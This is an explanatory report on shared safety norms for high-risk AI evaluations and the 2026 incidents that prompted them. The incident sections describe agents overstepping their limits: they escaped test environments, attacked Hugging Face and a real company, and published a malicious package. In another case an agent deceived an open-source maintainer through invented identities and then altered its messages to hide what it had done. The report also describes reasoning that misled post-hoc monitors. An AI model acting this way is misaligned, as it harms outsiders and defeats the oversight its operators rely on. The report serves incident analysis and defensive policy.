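# Shared norms among AI laboratories for running high-risk evaluations safely

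## What a high-risk evaluation is and who runs one

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Government institutes and some private organisations do the same. They test whether a model could, for example, break into a corporate network on its own or guide an untrained person through the laboratory work of making a virus. The most direct way to find out is to let the model try under controlled conditions, but such a test can cause harm. In 2026, AI systems being tested at several companies and a British government institute acted against real organisations that were not involved in the tests. Shared norms for high-risk evaluations are the safeguards these testers are trying to agree on. They cover how to isolate a test, how to monitor it, when to stop it and whom to tell if it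 goes wrong, and most of those that exist so far are voluntary.

### What makes a test hazardous

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It is high-risk if a failure of its safeguards could harm people or systems outside the test. For example, a model that is asked to attack a practice network could reach real computers if somebody has connected the network wrongly. An alarming topic alone does not make an evaluation high-risk. In a written quiz about viruses, the model's answers are saved to a file and a program marks them.

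High-risk evaluations are dangerous mostly because nobody yet understands the model, the testers may have deliberately weakened its safeguards, and the model has both a goal and tools.

Evaluators inevitably start a test without fully knowing what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. A company can design a finished product's controls around abilities it has already measured. But Lu (2026), of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the controls around a test may never have been tried against the behaviour the test brings out.

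Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and developers add separate filters (classifiers) that block misuse. In a test with "reduced safeguards", testers switch these protections off to measure the model's full capability, because a model that refuses a request might still be able to carry it out for someone who gets around the refusal. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls tests run before developers add guardrails "maximal capability evaluations". Testers may retrain the model, refine its instructions and give it extra software to bring out its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, takes a similar view. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a "helpful only" version of the model, without the usual training to avoid harm, among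 the things that good testing needs. The Forum says testers should have a specific attacker in mind, such as someone abusing paid access to a model, and should not assume an adversary with unlimited resources. This helps safety as well as accuracy, because testers can leave on any protection that the attacker could not have removed.

An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, by running commands or browsing the web. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines an agent as a system that takes in information and autonomously carries out actions in service of a specified goal. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer changes it and runs the test again. An agent, as Lu explains, can plan again within the same run, pick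 up another tool, look elsewhere for information or delegate part of the job. Testers usually specify the outcome and leave the method open, which pushes the agent towards any route that works. If the intended route is blocked, the agent may find a way to use the real internet, so a simulated setting does not guarantee safety.

### A cyber test from start to finish

In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the agent receives a goal, typically to find a protected piece of data. Security professionals call this format "capture the flag", and AISI favours it partly because a program can automatically check whether the agent found the flag.

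The target is a cyber range, a controlled network that simulates real-world systems. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network. AISI divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all.

The agent attacks the range from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it and keep it separate from the tester's other machines. A sandbox may still have internet access. In the July 2026 evaluation that AISI's *Incident Report* describes, virtual machines (simulated computers) kept the agents away from the institute's own infrastructure, but the testers deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. They also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI says that both choices had been common practice in the field.

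From there the agent works alone through many steps, and the testers score the result. Counting completed steps gives a finer measure than pass or fail, and lets testers see when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These scores do not directly measure a model's ability to break into real companies' networks. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reports that when American and British testers ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same range, they gave it initial access to the network, and that the range was vulnerable by design.

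### A biological test

Biology needs a different kind of test, because the open question is often whether a model helps a person do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

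The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without chatbots) and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

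This result does not prove that chatbots don't help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and the team warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial took place in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Participants had to complete safety training before they began, an ethics board approved the protocol, and the team had an institutional biosafety committee. The designers also kept the tasks biologically unconnected and chose non-pathogenic materials, so that even success at every task would not have produced anything dangerous. Most of the hazard was therefore removed before the trial began, which makes it a mild case by a strict reading of the definition. The remaining hazard came from giving novices access to unfiltered models. AISI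 likewise recommends that, where measuring a harmful ability directly would be dangerous, evaluators test a harmless stand-in and check carefully that it is a fair one.

An AI trial run in a physical laboratory is subject to the biosafety rules the laboratory already follows. Cyber evaluations can draw on general computer-security practice, but they have no standard as settled as biosafety levels. AISI, for example, decided for itself that its agents should have access to the open internet.

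### Where the category ends

Most ordinary benchmarking is not high-risk evaluation. A benchmark gives many models the same standardised tasks so that anyone can compare their scores, and the model usually only produces answers. But a benchmark can still be high-risk. The Last Ones also yields comparable scores over repeated runs, and it is plainly hazardous. The risk depends on what the model can reach while it works.

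Red-teaming is a deliberate search for flaws, and on a released product it usually tests the defences while they are switched on. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, then named CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities and built an attack that worked about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Such an exercise requires careful handling of what the testers learn, but it does not involve giving a little-understood model a goal to pursue with its protections removed. Red-teaming an unreleased system with its mitigations disabled can involve this, and it then counts as a high-risk evaluation.

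Monitoring after release differs in a more basic way because nobody has staged the situation. The company watches real use and blocks what it should not allow. During an evaluation, as Lu notes, testers may let an anticipated failure continue inside a contained environment to see what follows, but operators of a public service should not do that.

The hardest case for the definition is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer's software adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. If the tasks are hacking challenges, the agent has a goal, tools, a simulated network and a score, just as in a cyber evaluation, and it may not yet have its final safeguards. This is still training, because the purpose is to improve the model rather than measure it. The hazard is the same, and arguably worse, because training can reinforce an unwanted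 method that happened to succeed.

It seems better to keep the word "evaluation" narrow and apply the safeguards wherever the hazard arises, rather than widen its definition. NIST, NSA and CISA take this approach, addressing their guidance to organisations "training or evaluating" highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". If a norm covered only evaluations, any laboratory could avoid it by calling its test a training run.

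### Who runs the tests

Four kinds of organisation take part, and none of them can do the work well alone.

Developers have the models and control whether safeguards are turned off. They test their own products, but they have an interest in the outcome and lack some of the knowledge that governments hold about weapons and hostile states. Outside testers also find things that insiders miss. OpenAI says that AISI's work on its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

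National institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. Besides AISI, the most important is the American centre, which is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The institutes depend on developers for nearly everything they test. AISI asks for a model with its safeguards off, the ability to retrain it, and regular talks with the company's engineers. It also asks for enough time before release, since a thorough examination can take several weeks. It wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. Money is also a constraint. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that the American centre has far less staff and computing power than the big companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google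 and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

Independent evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test developers' models or examine their safety work. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. They need much the same access as the institutes but have no government backing when they ask for it. Their independence is also useful to governments. After its July incident, for example, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an outside review.

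Testing contractors are firms that build or host the test environments. Irregular does this for developers. SpecterOps sells managed cyber ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note from AISI crediting the firm with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. A contractor needs to know exactly what an agent is allowed to access, and its client needs to know what the contractor has actually connected.

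Governments have only recently gained access to AI models before their public release. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute has never been a regulator and, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes, does not approve or ban models. It had to ask developers for access, and within about a year it had run several tests on unreleased systems. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said at the time that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the American scheme in May 2026, by which point the American body had completed more than 40 evaluations.

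Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026, AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October, the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Britain's AI minister in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

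### Why one organisation's test concerns the others

These organisations share so much that a mistake at one usually matters to the others. They test the same models, and AISI's July evaluation covered seven models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever AISI learned about how those agents behave under pressure therefore also applied to their developers and to every other tester with access.

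They also share tools. AISI wrote its tests in Inspect, its free software framework, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 ran on a range called The Last Ones. Using a common range makes results comparable, and Lu argues that sharing infrastructure, along with the evidence that it is safe, could save each new team from checking everything from scratch. However, a flaw in a common range would affect every team that used it.

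Shared contractors and common practices can both expose several testers to the same risk. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the co-founder of a security company, traces live internet connections in Anthropic's tests to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A partner with several clients could have the same misunderstanding with each of them. Open internet access with the classifiers off was common practice, so when AISI's settings went wrong, other testers had reason to re-examine their own. By the column's count, about half of the incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of the parties it lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

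## The 2026 testing incidents compared

When AI agents began acting against outsiders during tests in 2026, each tester described the event in its own terms. AISI declared a security incident, and Anthropic described an operational failure. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a common term, "control incident", and defined it so that anyone can apply it to the published facts.

### The official definitions

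A control incident (in full, an "SI control incident") occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator imposed. SI stands for super intelligence, the term American agencies now use for AI of any level. The limits may be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", and they must serve to define the task's scope or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

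A full control incident doesn't require harm or even a successful attack. An agent that tries to trick a stranger and fails has still overstepped its limits. A near-miss would be a case where somebody connected a test machine to the internet by mistake, but the agent happened to find its flag without looking outside.

American law already defines a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a computer system or its information. In a control incident, National Law Review explains, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. The agencies also give examples outside computer security, such as an agent that contacts outsiders, spends money or moves machinery without authorisation. They also include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, which matters a good deal for the cases below.

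The clause about adversarial sources excludes some events from the definition. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. The same applies to a model deliberately built with a hidden trigger. TechRadar's columnist calls this a blind spot, since a company harmed by an agent is harmed either way. The agencies' choice makes more sense if the purpose is to learn about agents that depart from their mandate on their own, because an agent obeying an attacker is a different problem with different remedies.

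### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first case to become public was also the largest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were working on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well models find unknown flaws in software.

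Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although they should have been working in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's judgement, they seem to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

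This case clearly fits the definition. Nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they overcame an explicit control, the isolated environment.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cyber evaluations in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises involving test environments from Irregular, the contractor whose misunderstanding with Anthropic had left the machines online. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

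Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address, and when Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

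In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude had not known the company existed when it published the package.

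In the sixth run, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the application had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

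In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident of its own, which raised the overall count above six. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to computer security. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

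### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI had the advantage of catching its incident while the agents were still running. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs of seven models across the two. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. By the end of the day, it had also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's civilian cyber-defence agency, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

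A review of every run found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent malicious files and messages to real people, at least one of whom was suspicious enough to open the code in a purpose-built secure environment.

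AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident | AISI |
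|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic, with the same contractor | AISI |
| Was internet access intended? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the agent had been told | To work on tasks that involve finding software flaws | That it was in a simulation with no internet access | The same | To solve the range, with no explicit list of what was forbidden online |
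| Who noticed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | AISI's security team, through general monitoring |
| Time to public disclosure | 10 days from the start of the attack | Up to about four months from the event | At least seven months from the event | One week from detection |
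| Who was affected | Hugging Face | Three organisations, and 14 other systems that ran the package | Unnamed third parties | Open-source maintainers and other people the agents approached |

There were other cases. A TechRadar columnist, whose company sells security services, counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and puts the true number above 80. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

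Several of the known cases involved the same contractor. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of breaches at three laboratories involving a single vendor. It concludes that the fault lies in the supply chain for evaluations and not in four separate models. That is a fair reading of how Claude came to be online, but it doesn't account for AISI's case, where the internet connection was deliberate and the same model, Mythos 5, was again mainly responsible.

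The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that, in a later case on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had announced a wider pause by 25 September. The case was minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether it was "significant" enough to be a control incident. It was at least a near-miss, since an agent that can reach a chatbot it should not reach may be able to reach other things.

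### Whether a mistaken agent acts "uninstructed"

Anthropic's cases are hard to fit to the official definition because Claude was, in a sense, doing what it had been asked to do. A capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack another machine. In July Anthropic argued that Claude had pursued the assigned task under a false belief, so the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). On that view, one could say that Claude had been told to attack and only the target was wrong.

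This argument is strongest for the Opus 4.7 runs, where the exercise named a company and Claude attacked a company of that name. But the operator had directed it to attack a fictional company inside a closed network, and nobody had directed it to attack a real one. Telling an agent that it has no internet access also implies that the exercise is offline, and the definition covers implicit limits. The agencies list exploiting a human error as an example of a control incident, so the mistaken connection does not excuse what the agent did with it.

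So a mistaken agent is better described as acting uninstructed, because the official test depends on what the operator directed, not on what the agent believed. The agent's belief still matters for deciding what to fix. If Claude sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, correcting the configuration and the prompt might be enough, but otherwise the model needs work too.

Anthropic has since changed its mind about which of these it was facing. In its later assessment, it says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's statements in its reasoning. To test those statements, it restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently.

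As signs that the environment was real became clearer, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough to recognise and that Mythos 5 interpreted it in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and its attempts to examine the model's internal activity provided weak support for that interpretation.

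Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that a company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed because it could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The internal research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

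These experiments also give a practical reason to keep belief out of the definition. The company that built the models spent weeks on the experiments, with full access to the models, and still left the question partly open. If testers had to establish what an agent believed before deciding whether there was an incident to report, they could delay the decision almost indefinitely.

AISI also calls it "uncertain to what extent" its own model recognised that it was acting against real people, in a passage from its technical report quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. The concealment in the edited messages does not alone show that the model knew its target was a person, because an agent that believed it was in an exercise might equally deceive a character in that exercise.

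### Whether AISI's case was a failure of containment

AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox, which is true in the sense AISI means. No agent tried to break out or attack the institute's other systems, and none had to bypass restrictions to reach the internet, because AISI had left access open.

Containment ordinarily means keeping the effects of a test inside the test. The effects of this one reached strangers on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, so it would be odd to call the containment a success. AISI had a barrier between the agents and the institute, which held, but it relied on the models' own restraint to keep the agents from affecting the public.

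An incident still counts as a control incident if the agent compromises an implicit limit, even if it breaks no barrier. AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, and inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer is well outside that purpose. AISI admits that it gave no instruction forbidding this, and explains that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed one.

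If an operator never writes down the scope of a test, it can decide afterwards what the scope was. A laboratory hoping to avoid an embarrassing report could decide that the scope was wide. AISI instead leaned towards counting doubtful cases against itself, but a definition meant for many organisations cannot depend on all of them doing the same.

In AISI's account, one agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents followed them. Read literally, the exclusion for adversarial sources might cover those later agents, since they acted on another agent's instructions, but the agencies probably had human attackers in mind. AISI can also treat the whole chain as a single occurrence that began with an agent nobody had instructed, because the agencies wrote "one or more" agents.

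### Why the rates cannot be ranked

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's July count was 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. These rates cannot be meaningfully compared, mainly because their denominators measure different things, so the nearly 2,000-fold difference does not show that AISI's tests went wrong more often.

All 122 of AISI's runs belonged to one exercise with the internet open. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude *could* have obtained access, and they varied in model, benchmark, date and configuration. BTW Media notes that this figure is the scope of a review, not the denominator of a failure rate. A rate calculated this way depends heavily on how many transcripts are searched. Anthropic's second search confirmed seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. That is thousands of times lower than a rate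 based on the July figures, but the tests had not become correspondingly safer. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of runs in which the connection was live and the agent had a reason to use it.

The numerators differ too. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system. AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test, whether or not it succeeded, and the most serious attempts it recorded failed. AISI's total would probably be much smaller by Anthropic's standard.

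The runs were also not independent of one another, though using a simple percentage assumes they were. AISI traces most of its 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise, with the same company name.

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3% of Sol's and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The models faced broadly the same conditions, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between them, though the clustering makes the estimate of its size unreliable.

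Repeated controlled tests are a sounder basis for comparing models. Anthropic deliberately built a flawed simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. These percentages can be compared with one another because they all measure attempts at the same exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not predict behaviour on the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

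### What caused the incidents

The agents in all three organisations' tests were trying to solve the challenge they had been given, as CyberScoop observed when AISI's case became public. Neither Anthropic nor AISI attributes its incidents to a model pursuing a separate goal of its own. The common pattern is an agent that could not find the intended way to finish, or judged it unlikely to work, and kept searching more widely for another.

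Faults in the tests encouraged the agents' misbehavior. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its simulated target. But AISI also saw agents misbehave when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so badly specified tasks are only part of the explanation.

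The rest seems to lie in the models. Besides biased reasoning, Anthropic identifies recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep working at a task even when this could lead to harm. It had seen milder versions of both before. It searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The tendency has generally declined in newer models, and additional alignment training exercises reduced it further. This is encouraging, although Anthropic still cannot fully explain the tendency.

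### Which failures a common rule could have prevented

Anthropic's incidents were the most clearly preventable. If a rule had required someone to check every route to the internet before a run began, and Irregular and Anthropic had both followed it, the machines would have been offline and none of the seven affected runs could have reached a third party. Anthropic itself says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A ban on giving fictional targets the names of real companies would have removed the particular source of confusion that misled Opus 4.7.

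Requiring prompts to state what is in scope would have helped less reliably. The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 would often have stayed within the stated scope, while Mythos 5 disregarded a good deal of evidence before it stopped.

It is harder to judge whether a common rule would have helped AISI. A requirement to justify open internet access for each test, and to monitor it live wherever it was allowed, would probably have prevented the worst of the incident or cut it short. AISI has since adopted both measures. But a common rule drafted in the spring might only have written down the field's existing practice of open access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. To make a difference, a rule would have had to require a new review each time a more capable model arrived.

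Such rules could have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI already had an isolated environment, as a rule would have required, and its agents got out through a weakness that nobody knew about. Rules could not have guaranteed that the environment was secure, but they could have required a second barrier, or monitors able to detect hundreds of agents communicating with one another, and these might have limited the damage.

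A rule also cannot make a model weigh evidence fairly, and a model's poor reasoning can defeat the safeguards a rule requires. Anthropic replayed its incidents to see whether its newest monitors would have caught them. The monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitors accepted this too. A laboratory could have followed a rule to monitor its agents' reasoning and still judged that run harmless.

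## Safeguards for testing, and what they cost the measurement

NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten key practices on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that CyberScoop called them the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies drew on NIST's framework for handling computer-security incidents and on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. They also took comments from a consortium group that works on monitoring and containing agents. The practices are voluntary. The first seven cover a test from preparation to restart, and the last three concern reporting.

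### What the American agencies recommend

Under Practices 1 and 2, which cover preparation, operators should design their controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (quoted in National Law Review). They should therefore not rely on an agent failing to notice a test machine's poorly secured connection.

An agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, a rule known as least privilege. Where possible, operators should build the infrastructure for a single use and then discard it. They should block network access to everything except a list of approved destinations (an allowlist) and route the traffic through a gateway they monitor. The agencies warn particularly about agents copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and agents running a model where nobody is watching.

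Operators should also have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA quotes a restriction that operators should use AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The restriction makes sense because an AI system trying to defeat a safeguard has a goal and tools, so the exercise is itself a high-risk evaluation.

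The agencies also recommend a scale for rating the severity of incidents, regular drills, a channel through which outsiders can raise the alarm, and independent external auditors. Every training run, evaluation or deployment should be preceded by a structured risk assessment, and should begin only if senior leaders accept the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it could let others repeat AISI's mistake of relying on a judgement made for weaker models. Operators therefore need to write a new assessment when a more capable model arrives.

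For detection (practices 3 and 4), operators should define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions in advance, which AISI had not done in July. They should then watch for unexpected activity, keep the monitoring and its records beyond the agents' reach, and test the monitors as they test other controls. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain something designed to mislead the monitor.

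The TechRadar columnist objects that the agencies leave identity out of the layers they want monitored, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but his point is fair for the organisations that agents reached in 2026, because their own login records were evidence the agent had not written itself. However, ExecutiveGov notes that the agencies do refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

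Under practices 5 and 6, operators should stop the activity and keep the evidence when something goes wrong. They should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and check whether those agents were involved or had the same faulty controls. They should also revoke any credentials the agent obtained. If a monitor stops working or someone has tampered with it, they should shut down even if no agent has visibly misbehaved.

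The evidence to keep includes the model's weights, the test environment and tamper-evident, time-stamped logs, as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. These checks are useful because a model may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, which was a risk in Anthropic's wider search, where Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude's own behaviour. Keeping so much material also has legal consequences, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile it with their privacy duties and data-deletion schedules before an incident happens.

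Practice 7 covers recovery. Operators should rebuild from verified versions of the model, software and settings, and fix or report whatever weakness the agent exploited. They should then confirm that every layer of containment works and that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. They should also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

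The agencies add a precaution they call "training-safe recovery" for incidents during training. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving could teach the model to avoid being caught. Recovery should therefore neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

### The Australian guidance and AISI's three changes

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It is narrower than the American practices, covering only tests of AI for cyber capability or for use in cyber defence. ASD focuses on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. ASD wrote it for the senior leaders who authorise such tests and the technical teams who run them.

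ASD lists four key actions. Organisations should work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit permissions and issue credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked at once. They should also rehearse emergency shutdown and use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests. ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. That summer, prompts had failed in Anthropic's tests and built-in safeguards had failed in AISI's.

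In August, AISI promised to make three changes to its own work before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made them. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of both the evaluations and their environments.

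The table sets the American practices beside ASD's key actions and main cautions and AISI's three changes.

| Safeguard | NIST, NSA and CISA | ASD | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Only what the task requires; approved network destinations, through a monitored gateway | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | Tighter controls on internet access |
| Monitoring | Yes, including in real time, with tests of the monitors | Yes, along with human oversight | Yes, in real time |
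| Design of the test | Define each agent's boundary and permitted actions | Consider possible misuse first; do not rely on prompts alone | Reassess evaluations and their environments |
| Emergency stop | Shutdown policies and rapid means of stopping agents | Rehearse shutdown | Not one of the three changes, though AISI stopped all its runs in July |
| Outside audit | Recommended | Not among the four key actions | Not one of the three changes, though AISI planned a review by METR |
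| Checks before restarting | Confirm that controls work and would have caught the incident | Not among the four key actions, which do include learning from incidents | Complete the three changes |

The three documents agree most closely on limiting what an agent can reach and monitoring what it does. They appeared within six weeks of one another, after the same summer of incidents, so their agreement is better evidence of a shared view of the problem than of safeguards that work. They differ more on who checks the tester, and only the American agencies make outside audits part of their core advice.

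### Relaxing the inside while the outside holds

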